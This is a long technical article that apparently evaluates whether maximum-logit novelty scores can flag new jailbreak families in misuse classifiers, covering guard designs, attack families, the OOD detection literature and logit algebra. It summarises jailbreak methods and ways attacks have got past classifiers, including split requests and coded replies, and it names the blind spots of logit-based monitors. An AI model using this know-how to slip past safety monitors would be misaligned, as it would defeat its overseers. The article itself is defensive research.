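# Can maximum-logit (MaxLogit) scores flag new types of jailbreak in AI misuse classifiers?

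## Background: misuse classifiers, attack families and unfamiliar inputs

A misuse classifier is a model that labels what people send to an AI service, or what the service sends back, as safe or unsafe so that the service can block it or pass it to a reviewer. Many papers call it a guard model or guardrail. Its hardest cases are jailbreaks, which *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines as prompts written to get round a system's safeguards and draw out material it would otherwise refuse to give. When Maple, Yucel and colleagues applied eleven known attacks to eight open-weight language models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

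Developers train misuse classifiers on known attacks, but attackers keep inventing new ones. One proposal for catching new attacks, which needs little computation, is to flag an input when the classifier's largest raw output, its maximum logit (MaxLogit), is unusually low. The theory is that an unfamiliar input should not produce a high output for any known class. Nobody appears to have published a test of MaxLogit on whole jailbreak types withheld from training. The nearest evidence concerns other novelty scores, such as the energy score, a related, smoothed measure computed from the same raw outputs.

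### Where the classifier sits

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), sorts guards by when they act. A guard can check the prompt before it reaches the model, inspect the model's internal activity during the reply, or check the finished reply before the user gets it. The survey counts a jailbreak as successful only if the guard lets the exchange through and the model produces harmful content despite its safety training.

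Checking prompts is a different task from checking replies. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 41,944 prompt–reply pairs from seven models, and at least 93% of the replies to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Existing guards built for prompts or for other definitions of harm were right in at most half of their alarms when judged by whether the reply was harmful. A single language model labelled all the replies, so the exact figures depend on that judge, but the gap between malicious prompts and harmful replies is wide.

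*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first published system of this kind, which had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got around it by scattering the pieces of a harmful request through innocent-looking text, or by having the model answer in coded language that makes sense only alongside the prompt. The replacement, an exchange classifier, reads the reply together with the prompt. Human testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is roughly half the old one, although it is based on only two cases.

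Services now combine several of these positions. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers run on every request to the company's Fable models and also cover files, search results and stored memory. They can block a request before the reply starts or partway through it, and most blocked requests then go to a less capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists classifiers that read the model's internal activations during generation, real-time scanning of certain conversations, and separate systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

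Guards also differ in how they are built. Wang and colleagues distinguish fixed rules, statistical classifiers, and guards that are themselves large language models. Meta's Llama Guard 2 is in the last group. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), it writes out a verdict of safe or unsafe and names the content category that the text violates. Linear probes need little extra compute because they take a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has already produced. Cunningham and colleagues use one to screen all traffic.

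### Training data

A classifier's training set determines which inputs will later count as familiar. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) uses 13,000 harmful prompts from an Anthropic red-teaming collection (prompts that people wrote to provoke bad behaviour) and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, with three jailbreak collections kept back for testing. Because the harmless prompts all come from one source, much ordinary traffic could look unfamiliar. According to *RSafe* (2025), OpenAI's moderation classifier was trained on more than 150,000 labelled samples, some from real use and some synthetic. Labels can also go beyond safe and unsafe. *GLiGuard* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to tag each unsafe example with a harm category and a jailbreak strategy.

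Anthropic trains its misuse classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written constitution, a set of rules about what is harmful and what is permissible. It adds large pools of harmless text to reduce false alarms. When its biology classifier proved too broad, the company rewrote the constitution, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%.

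A classifier can learn misleading cues from its training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that guards that rely on keywords catch many unsafe prompts but also refuse harmless ones that share their vocabulary. It also warns that if foreign scripts appear in training mainly as a disguise for attacks, the classifier learns to treat the script itself as a sign of an attack.

### Attack families

An attack family is a group of jailbreak prompts made by the same method. The method is separate from the harm. Maple and colleagues keep "hazards" (violent crime, say, or self-harm) apart from "attacks", because one method can serve any hazard and one hazard can arrive by any method. Five families recur, and *TERM* (2026), a paper on jailbreak defence, and Wang and colleagues between them describe examples of each:

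- **Role-play templates** instruct the model to answer as a character with no scruples.
- **Encoded or translated text** hides the request in a cipher, or puts it in a language, such as Zulu, where the model's safety training is thin.
- **Optimised suffixes** are strings, often unreadable, that a search algorithm appends to a request and adjusts piece by piece until the model complies.
- **Split-up requests** break a harmful question into parts that look innocent separately.
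- **Multi-turn attacks** start a conversation harmlessly and move it by small steps towards the forbidden subject.

The boundaries between attack families are partly a matter of convention. The MLCommons taxonomy has four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and it assigns every attack to exactly one mechanism. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven families, including persuasion and privilege escalation. A prompt may use a new mechanism but belong to a familiar family, so any claim that a classifier met an "unseen" attack depends on how attacks are grouped.

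The families also differ widely in size. In the red-teaming challenge behind *Guarding the Guardrails*, impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 696 dialogues, 51% of the total. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) caution in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that well-publicised styles tend to dominate test collections, while structurally different ones, such as encoding, are underrepresented. Their scheme excludes multi-turn attacks, which are particularly hard to catch for any alarm that scores one message at a time, since each message may be ordinary. The survey *SoK* (2026) finds that most published multi-turn methods stay within one session, while a few require a defender to link evidence across sessions.

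### Closed sets, open sets and out-of-distribution inputs

A closed-set classifier must assign every input to one of its training classes. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs will label a photograph of a bus as a cat or a dog. Open-set recognition adds the option of "none of these". Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, write C for the set of known classes and U for the set of unseen ones. In the closed-set case, every test label is in C, and the classifier returns p(y|x), a probability for each known class y given the input x. In the open-set case, the label may be in C or U, and the classifier also returns a score S(y ∈ C | x) for whether the input belongs to any known class.

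An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is drawn from a different distribution than the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs receives a drawing of one. Vaze and colleagues use "open-set recognition" only for detecting new classes and "OOD detection" for detecting any kind of shift. Yang and colleagues think the two fields are closer than that, because most OOD research also looks for new classes. The differences they list are mostly practical: open-set tests usually split one dataset by class, OOD tests bring in other datasets, and open-set researchers discourage extra training data.

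Whether a new jailbreak fits the open-set definition depends on the classifier's labels. If the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", the jailbreak belongs to the existing "unsafe" class, and its new wording is a covariate shift. If the labels name attack families, the same prompt belongs to an unseen class. Yang and colleagues mention a looser definition that suits misuse better, under which OOD detection means finding inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The classifier can already stop new jailbreaks that it labels unsafe, so a novelty alarm is needed only for those it labels safe.

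### Logits, thresholds and error rates

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_k is the logit for class k. A prompt with logits of 5.5 for safe and 1.5 for unsafe comes out as 98% safe.

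An alarm flags every input whose score falls on the wrong side of a chosen threshold. Suppose five harmless prompts have largest logits of 7, 6, 5, 4 and 2, and four prompts from a new attack family have 5.5, 3, 2.5 and 1. With a threshold of 3.5, the alarm flags every prompt that scores below 3.5.

- The **false-positive rate (FPR)** is the share of harmless inputs that the alarm flags. Here that is one in five, or 20%.
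- The **true-positive rate (TPR)**, or recall, is the share of attacks that it flags: three in four, or 75%.
- The **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random attack looks more suspicious than a random harmless input. There are 20 ways to pair an attack with a harmless prompt, and the attack has the lower logit in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

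Lowering the threshold to 1.5 eliminates the false alarms but reduces the TPR to 25%. The AUROC stays at 0.75 because it summarises all thresholds, so it can overstate how well an alarm performs when it must run at a very low FPR. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. In the OOD literature, Yang and colleagues count normal inputs as the positives, so a "true-positive rate" there describes the harmless inputs.

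If the attack with a score of 5.5 has the same logits as the softmax example, the classifier assigns it a 98% probability of being safe, and the alarm doesn't flag it either. Any threshold that catches this confident miss also flags at least three of the five harmless prompts.

### The four kinds of input

A novelty score is any number that rises as an input becomes less familiar, such as MaxLogit with its sign reversed. In live traffic, an alarm based on such a score receives four kinds of input.

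| Input | Example | Right label | Novelty score, if the theory holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmless | An everyday coding question | Safe | Low |
| Unfamiliar harmless | A cooking question in a language rare in the training data | Safe | High |
| Known attack | A role-play template like those in the training data | Unsafe | Low |
| New attack | A prompt made by a method absent from the training data | Unsafe | High |

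The classifier's own label covers known attacks, and the alarm is meant to catch new ones. The table shows the alarm's basic weakness, which is that unfamiliar harmless inputs also get high scores because the score measures unfamiliarity, not harm. Yang and colleagues note that novelty detection researchers do not usually regard novel inputs as malicious and value them as material to learn from.

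A service that blocked every input with a high novelty score would also block harmless requests in an unusual language or file format. Jailbreak tests may already show a similar problem. Three of the five larger models that Maple and colleagues examined gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. One explanation they consider is that these models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for.

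### What the alarm is for

It is more sensible to send flagged inputs to a second check than to refuse them, and to warn the people running the service that a new jailbreak method may be in circulation. A service can escalate more traffic than it can refuse, as Cunningham and colleagues show. In one version of their system, a light classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a stronger one. Refusing 10% of traffic would make a product unusable, but most users never notice a second check. Their final production system, which also has two stages, ultimately flagged 0.05% of traffic. If people do the second check, the time they have limits escalation to a much smaller share of traffic. OpenAI (2025) says it combines automated systems with human review.

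Early warning of a new jailbreak is useful because developers can quickly retrain a classifier once they know what to train it on. In June 2026, days after the release of Claude Fable 5, Amazon researchers reported a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it trained a new classifier within about two weeks, and that this classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic considered the problem minor, but it was outside researchers who gave the warning, and an attacker would not have reported the bypass.

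An alarm can miss most attacks and still be useful for this purpose. At the 25% TPR from the example above, an attacker who sent 20 prompts would have a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.75²⁰) of setting off the alarm at least once if each prompt's chance were independent. But real prompts are not independent. Those from one template will tend to get similar scores, so the alarm may flag nearly all of them or none, and a family of attacks that the classifier confidently misses could continue for weeks without setting it off.

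## Computing the maximum-logit score, and why it works on images

A MaxLogit alarm needs no training of its own because it uses logits that the classifier already produces. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed MaxLogit in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* for classifiers that sort photographs into hundreds of classes, and most of the evidence for it still concerns photographs.

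### The procedure

1. Run the trained classifier on the input.
2. Take its logits.
3. Keep the largest.
4. Flag the input if that number is at or below a threshold.

In symbols, for a classifier with C classes and a threshold τ:

MaxLogit(x) = max(z_1, …, z_C); flag x if MaxLogit(x) ≤ τ

Lei, Ji and Liu (2025), in *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, choose τ so that a high fraction of familiar data, such as 95%, scores above it. This requires no examples of unfamiliar data. It fixes the false-alarm rate on familiar data (5% here), but developers don't learn what share of unfamiliar inputs it will catch. Each classifier also needs its own threshold, because a maximum logit of 7 may be high for one classifier and low for another.

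Two other scores use the same logits. The older baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

MSP(x) = max_k exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The other is the energy score, which Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe as one of the most frequently used:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Unfamiliar inputs should have a low MSP, a low MaxLogit and a high energy. To see how the three are related, write m for the largest logit and take exp(m) out of the sum:

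E(x) = −m − c, where c = log(1 + Σ exp(z_j − m)), summed over every class except the top one

When one logit dominates, exp(z_j − m) is close to zero for every other class, so c is close to zero and the energy is close to minus MaxLogit. The gap is largest, at log C, when all the logits are equal. That is about 6.9 for a thousand classes and 0.7 for two. For a misuse classifier with few labels, results for the energy score are therefore a fair guide to MaxLogit, though not a substitute for testing it.

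The same quantity c also gives the MSP, because log MSP = −c. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) uses this algebra to compare the scores. If all three scores are defined so that higher means more familiar, large runner-up logits raise the energy score, lower the MSP, and don't affect MaxLogit.

### What softmax discards

Here are three inputs to a classifier with three classes:

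| Logits | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 5 | 0.98 | 10 | −10.02 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.98 | 5 | −5.02 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.33 | 10 | −11.10 |

Subtracting 5 from each of the logits (10, 6, 5) gives (5, 1, 0). Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both sets give the same top probability, and no MSP threshold can separate them. A MaxLogit threshold of 7 flags (5, 1, 0) and passes (10, 6, 5).

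The logits (10, 10, 10) show the opposite error. Suppose the three classes are similar dog breeds and the photograph shows a dog that could be any of them. The image is familiar and only the breed is in doubt, but the MSP falls to 0.33, which makes it look like the strangest of the three images. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to avoid this error. In a classifier with a thousand classes, many classes look alike, so the probability spreads across them even when the image is ordinary.

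MaxLogit depends on the overall level of the logits, which the training loss usually doesn't fix. Classifiers usually learn by reducing a loss computed from the softmax probabilities, and adding the same number to every logit doesn't change that loss. The loss therefore doesn't require familiar images to have a top logit of 10 rather than 5. If familiar images do score higher, that is a side effect of how networks learn.

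### Why unfamiliar images get smaller logits

Just before its last layer, a network has turned the image into a list of numbers, its feature vector φ(x). The last layer holds one vector w_k for each class. Leaving out the small constant that some networks add, the logit is the product of the two:

z_k = w_k · φ(x) = |w_k| |φ(x)| cos θ_k

where θ_k is the angle between them. A logit can be small because the feature vector points away from the class vector, or because the feature vector is short.

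Vaze and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to have short feature vectors. They trained a small network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used the other four as unknowns. Feature vectors from known and unknown classes had similar lengths at the start of training, but those from the known classes grew much more as training went on.

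Their explanation starts from the loss for one training image of class c:

loss = −w_c · φ(x) + log Σ_j exp(w_j · φ(x))

If the network classifies an image correctly, a longer feature vector widens the lead of the right class and reduces the loss. On a hard image, which the network may get wrong, a longer vector can widen the lead of a wrong class, so training lowers the wrong logits, and in practice this shortens the vector. The network therefore learns to produce long vectors for easy images and short ones for hard ones. Vaze and colleagues suggest that it then also produces short vectors for images from new classes. In their experiment, the length of the feature vector alone worked very well as a novelty score.

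Softmax keeps a little of this signal. Halving the feature vector halves every logit, so (20, 12, 10) becomes (10, 6, 5). MaxLogit drops by half, while the MSP falls only from 0.9996 to 0.976.

The formula also shows that any part of the feature vector at right angles to all the class vectors has no effect on the logits. The features may contain signs that an input is unusual, but MaxLogit will not reflect them if they lie entirely in that part. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot shared by all scores computed from logits, which cannot detect an unfamiliar input that produces confident logits.

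### Missing familiar features

One explanation is the "familiarity hypothesis", which holds that MaxLogit works mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. Each number in the feature vector acts roughly like a detector for some pattern that helped the network in training, such as fur, a wheel or a wing. The network has no detector for whatever makes an unknown object new, but a photograph of the object activates fewer of the detectors that count towards any known class, so every logit stays low.

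If this is right, the score should make two kinds of mistake. It will wrongly flag a familiar object that is partly hidden, because fewer of its usual features are visible. It will also miss an unknown object photographed beside a familiar one, because the familiar object's features keep the maximum logit high. The second mistake is more worrying for misuse detection, because an attacker can deliberately add familiar material, for example by burying a harmful request in pages of ordinary text.

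Lei and colleagues reach a similar view through a mathematical model in which images of a known class contain that class's main features at full strength, while unfamiliar images contain only weak traces of known features plus noise. Their example is a car whose headlights look a little like a cat's eyes, which slightly raises the "cat" logit. Under these assumptions, an ideal classifier gives familiar images higher maximum logits than unfamiliar ones. That conclusion follows largely from assuming that unfamiliar images contain only weak traces. In their measurements, the average maximum logit was higher for familiar data than for six unfamiliar datasets, but a network trained only on familiar data still gave some unfamiliar images very high logits.

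Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, think the problem goes deeper than errors on a few images. A classifier learns only the features that help distinguish its training classes, and these may not distinguish a new class from them. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training hadn't required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their feature vectors overlapped heavily. A score based on distances between feature vectors got an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Logits are computed from the same vectors, so they can't recover a difference that the vectors lack.

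Li and colleagues also separate two kinds of uncertainty that logit scores don't distinguish: which known label is right, and whether the input belongs to the training distribution at all. An ambiguous but familiar image has a lot of the first kind, while an unfamiliar image that the classifier confidently mislabels has almost none of it. MaxLogit handles some ambiguous images better than the MSP does, as the dog example shows, but it doesn't help with confident mislabelling, which in misuse detection means a confident miss, where the classifier confidently labels a harmful input harmless.

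How often this happens depends on how the classifier's features line up with the novelty, and only tests can settle that.

### The first large tests

Hendrycks and colleagues tested MaxLogit on two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet-1K (photographs in 1,000 classes) and the other on Places365 (photographs of 365 kinds of scene). They used random noise, close-up textures and photographs from other collections as unfamiliar inputs. With AUROC expressed as a percentage, the averages were:

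| Training data | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| Places365 | 76.0 | 85.8 |

The gain on Places365 is less impressive than it looks because more than half of it comes from a single set of computer-generated blobs, on which the AUROC rose from 72 to 98. On Places69, which contains real photographs of scene types missing from the training data, the AUROC rose only from 61 to 64. Places69 is the closest of the paper's tests to a new class, and both scores did badly on it. On ImageNet, MaxLogit was better on all three sets of real photographs but worse on one kind of random noise, where the AUROC fell from 89 to 79.

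The advantage also depends on having many classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, MaxLogit scored 90.22 and the MSP 90.08. This is consistent with the dog-breed explanation, since an image rarely fits more than one of those classes. Most misuse classifiers don't have hundreds of overlapping labels, so the main reason Hendrycks and colleagues gave for preferring MaxLogit may hardly apply to them.

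The results on photographs with several labels at once are more encouraging. Here the network judges each class separately, and the probabilities need not add up to one. With images from 20 unseen classes as the unfamiliar inputs, MaxLogit reached an AUROC of 90.9 on PASCAL VOC and 90.3 on MS-COCO. Averaging the logits instead gave 47.9 and 55.5, so the largest logit carried information that the average did not. Applying a softmax to the logits to get an MSP lowered the AUROC by 19.6 points on MS-COCO.

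### Better classifiers and better novelty scores

Two years later, Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes were also better at detecting unknown ones. They trained the MSP baseline and two versions of a more elaborate method on standard small datasets, and the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones was 0.95. The opposite result was plausible, since a network that fits its training classes very closely might assign every input to one of them.

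They then improved the ordinary classifier and read its maximum logit. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown, the published AUROC for the MSP baseline was 57.7, and theirs was 83.0. People often quote this rise as a success for MaxLogit, but the breakdown shows that almost all of it came from better training:

| Change | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Published MSP baseline, 30 passes through the training data | 57.7 |
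| MSP, 100 passes | 68.9 |
| MaxLogit on the same network | 69.6 |
| MaxLogit, 200 passes, better learning schedule | 74.8 |
| MaxLogit, 200 passes, more varied training images | 76.6 |
| MaxLogit, 600 passes | 78.2 |
| MaxLogit, with a gentler start to training and softened labels | 83.0 |

Switching the score from MSP to MaxLogit added 0.7 points at the stage where its effect was measured separately. With the fully improved training, MSP reached 82.7. The switch added more on CIFAR-10, where MaxLogit scored 93.6 and MSP scored 90.1. If text behaves like images, a team with limited time would therefore probably gain more by improving its classifier than by replacing one logit score with another.

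Vaze and colleagues justify the correlation with an argument about calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its predictions are right as often as its confidence implies, so 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. With unlimited data, the usual training loss is lowest when the classifier is perfectly calibrated. More accurate classifiers should be closer to that minimum and so better calibrated, which would make low confidence a more reliable sign that something is wrong.

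The calibration argument has a gap. Calibration only describes predictions on the known classes, so a classifier can be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs and still label every aeroplane a dog with 99% confidence. It also depends only on the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit changes MaxLogit without affecting calibration. The feature-length explanation fits MaxLogit better, though the correlation is an observation and doesn't depend on either explanation.

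The correlation was weaker on the larger ImageNet dataset. Across different network designs, it was 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were dissimilar. Within a single family of networks, it was almost perfect. The vision transformer (ViT) departed from the trend, but its developers had pretrained it on a larger image collection that included the supposedly unknown classes. A guard model built on a language model may have the same problem, because the language model's training data may already have described a "new" jailbreak.

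### New classes that resemble old ones

Many early tests involved easy distinctions, such as telling vehicles from bees and babies. Vaze and colleagues built harder tests from datasets in which every class is a variety of the same thing. For CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, they trained on 100 species and sorted the rest by how many visible attributes, such as bill shape and breast colour, each shared with the training species.

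| Collection | AUROC, dissimilar unknown classes | AUROC, similar unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 88.3 | 79.3 |
| Aircraft models | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| ImageNet | 78.7 | 72.8 |

The number of unknown classes mattered much less. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen classes lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to confidently mistake new classes for similar known ones.

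If a new jailbreak family resembles older attacks, it may score as familiar, but the classifier will probably still label it unsafe. The more serious problem is a new family that reads like ordinary harmless requests, which attackers have every reason to write. These prompts get a high logit for "safe", so they score as familiar and the classifier labels them safe.

### Recent comparisons on images

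By 2025, MaxLogit had become a baseline for newer methods to beat. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) compared 15 existing scores on four image classifiers. Shijo and colleagues covered six classifiers, and *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) covered CLIP and DINOv2, two large pretrained image models. The table gives the average AUROC, with ImageNet as the familiar data in every comparison. Each comparison used a different mix of unfamiliar images, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

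| Classifier | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Gursoy and Mansard) | 80.63 | 83.02 | 82.68 |
| RegNet (Gursoy and Mansard) | 87.13 | 91.86 | 92.09 |
| ViT-B/16 (Gursoy and Mansard) | 79.78 | 75.92 | 70.70 |
| Swin-T (Gursoy and Mansard) | 81.53 | 80.23 | 77.27 |
| MobileNetV3 (Shijo and colleagues) | 77.64 | 83.17 | 83.61 |
| EfficientNetV2 (Shijo and colleagues) | 81.87 | 79.06 | 75.96 |
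| CLIP | 82.04 | 88.16 | 88.24 |
| DINOv2 | 87.31 | 84.74 | 82.07 |

MaxLogit beats the MSP on four of the eight classifiers and does worse on the other four. It lies between the MSP and the energy score in seven of the eight rows, roughly as one would expect from the algebra, since the runner-up logits affect the other two scores in opposite directions. MaxLogit is therefore a reasonable compromise for someone who can't test all three, though anyone with the logits can compute the other two with almost no extra computation.

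In Gursoy and Mansard's results, MaxLogit is ahead on ResNet-50 and RegNet, which are convolutional networks, and behind on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, which are transformers. It is also behind on EfficientNetV2, which is convolutional, so the results don't divide neatly by architecture. A consistent disadvantage on transformers would be a problem for misuse classifiers built on language models, which are mostly transformers. The ranking can also change with the set-up, even for one design. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports ResNet-50 averages of 84.62 for the MSP, 84.33 for MaxLogit and 84.03 for energy, which is practically a tie.

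A more accurate classifier design does not reliably make MaxLogit work better. In Shijo and colleagues' tests, EfficientNetV2 classified 84.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly and MobileNetV3 77.9%, yet MaxLogit worked better on MobileNetV3 by four points. The correlation that Vaze and colleagues found may still hold when a team improves one classifier without changing its design.

Averages also hide where the logit level helps. On a ResNet-50, Djurisic and colleagues compared the MSP with the energy score, a close relative of MaxLogit. The two scored about the same on unfamiliar images that resemble ImageNet's classes (76.02 for the MSP and 75.89 for energy), but the energy score did better on plainly different images (89.47 against 85.23). If text behaves the same way, the logit level should help more with strange-looking attacks, such as encoded text or unreadable suffixes, than with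 fluent prompts in plain English.

With an AUROC in the low eighties, catching nearly everything unfamiliar also means many false alarms. Gursoy and Mansard report the share of familiar images that each score flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. For MaxLogit, the share was 39% on RegNet, 53% on ResNet-50, 74% on Swin-T and 86% on ViT-B/16. No service could review that much of its traffic. An early-warning alarm can be useful with a much lower catch rate, but these comparisons don't include each score's catch rate at a very low false-positive rate.

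Newer scores do better on average. CADRef, the best of those Gursoy and Mansard tested, averaged 87.12 over the four classifiers, against 82.76 for MaxLogit, but it needs feature vectors from the training data. Shijo and colleagues raised the average on their six classifiers from 81.89 to 86.86 by adding about 100 of the other logits to the largest one, choosing them separately for each classifier. A misuse classifier with only a handful of labels has too few logits to use this method.

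One argument for MaxLogit is that it rarely fails outright. *CORE* finds that logit scores are the most consistent family across network designs. In Gursoy and Mansard's comparison, MaxLogit's lowest AUROC on any classifier was 75.92, while ASH and DICE each fell below 55 on one of the transformers. Those two methods alter the network's activations or weights before scoring.

### From images to text

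There is much less evidence on text. *AP-OOD* (2026) reports that most novelty scores were designed for vision, that many assume a classifier supplies the features, and that applying them to text is not straightforward because language is sequential. A misuse classifier that gives one verdict on a whole prompt avoids part of this difficulty because it produces a single set of logits, like an image classifier. A guard model that writes out its verdict word by word is less like an image classifier.

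The score works moderately well in the comparisons above, but they all used images, so they don't show that it will work as well on prompts. Li and colleagues' objection, however, applies to prompts too. A classifier can learn to separate harmless prompts from known attacks without learning the features that distinguish a new attack, just as their network could learn its training task without learning the features that distinguish a dog.

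## Choosing the classifier and the labels to read logits from

MaxLogit measures something different in each of the four main designs of misuse classifier, because the meaning of the largest logit depends on the labels the classifier was trained with.

| Design | What MaxLogit is | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Two logits, safe and unsafe | The logit of the winning label | The classifier is unsure of its verdict |
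| One output, a score for unsafe | Undefined until someone picks a convention | Depends on the convention |
| One logit per attack family or harm category, plus one for harmless | The logit of the best-fitting class | The input fits no class well |
| A language model that writes "safe" or "unsafe" | The logit of the word it is about to write | The verdict is unsure, or neither word fits |

### Two logits, safe and unsafe

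The larger of two numbers equals their mean plus half the distance between them. For a classifier with two logits:

MaxLogit = z̄ + |d|/2, where z̄ = (z_safe + z_unsafe)/2 and d = z_safe − z_unsafe

The classifier's confidence in its own label depends only on the gap d:

MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−|d|))

MaxLogit therefore adds information beyond the maximum softmax probability (MSP) only through the mean logit, z̄, which the usual training loss barely constrains.

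That loss is cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the right label. Its slope with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the true one (*Cross Entropy in Deep Learning of Classifiers Is Unnecessary*, 2023). Suppose the classifier gives a safe training prompt a 90% probability of being safe. The slope is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for the safe logit and 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 for the unsafe one. Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its slope, so it pushes the safe logit up and the unsafe logit down equally hard, with no net push on their mean.

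The same cancellation happens in the weights. Each logit is the dot product of a class vector and the feature vector φ(x), so a training step adds some multiple of φ(x) to w_safe and subtracts the same multiple from w_unsafe. The mean vector, w̄ = (w_safe + w_unsafe)/2, therefore keeps its initial value. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) explains that this happens because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

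Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) prove in *Transformative or Conservative?* that, in idealised training with infinitely small steps, cross-entropy keeps the sum of the output layer's weights over the classes constant. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The paper's theorem on weight decay implies that the sum then shrinks towards zero. With two classes, the updates to paired weights also cancel under Adam, a popular training algorithm that rescales each weight's step by the size of its recent slopes, because the paired weights' slopes are always equal in size and opposite in sign.

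The mean logit is therefore z̄ = w̄ · φ(x), where w̄ is a random vector left over from before training. Suppose the classifier has 768 features, each with a magnitude of about 1, and starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. The mean logit then typically has a magnitude of about 0.4, while a confident verdict may have a half-gap of 5 or more. If w̄ has shrunk to zero, MaxLogit is |d|/2. The energy score then also depends only on |d|, so MaxLogit, energy and the MSP rank prompts in the same order and have the same AUROC.

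This result is derived, and nobody appears to have published measurements of how much z̄ varies between familiar and unfamiliar prompts in a real misuse classifier. A team can check its own classifier in minutes by computing MaxLogit and |d| for a few thousand prompts and comparing the two rankings. If the rankings nearly match, the MaxLogit alarm is effectively just a threshold on the classifier's confidence.

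The score could still reflect novelty to some extent. The gap equals (w_safe − w_unsafe) · φ(x), so a short feature vector produces a small gap. If unfamiliar prompts have short feature vectors, as Vaze and colleagues found for unfamiliar images, they will get a lower MaxLogit and a lower MSP, but neither score can distinguish an unfamiliar prompt from an ordinary borderline one. A short vector also pulls z̄ towards zero, which lowers MaxLogit if z̄ is normally positive and raises it if z̄ is normally negative. Which happens depends on the random starting weights.

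As with images, MaxLogit cannot detect signs of novelty that do not change any class's logit. A score computed directly from the features, such as the Mahalanobis distance, might detect them.

A different training loss can give z̄ a training signal. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* is a small open classifier that labels prompts "benign" or "malicious". According to its model card, its loss combines cross-entropy with a penalty for large negative energy on benign prompts, an idea taken from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). Large negative energy means large logits, so the penalty acts on the overall level of the logits, and therefore on z̄.

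The penalty in Meta's training loss seems to work against a MaxLogit alarm, because the alarm needs familiar harmless prompts to have high top logits and the penalty holds those logits down. Meta used the loss to reduce false positives on unfamiliar data. It credits the loss with raising the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate from 21.2% to 97.5%, though the new version also had more training data. A team that wanted a MaxLogit alarm might instead try a loss that rewards high logits on familiar prompts, but it could lose some of that improvement in detection.

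### Hesitation and confident misses

Suppose the classifier gives a new attack a safe logit of 6 and an unsafe logit of −5, which makes its predicted probability of being safe 99.998%. The alarm flags anything with a MaxLogit of 3 or less. MaxLogit here is the mean of the two logits (0.5) plus half the gap between them (5.5), which is 6, so the alarm doesn't flag the attack.

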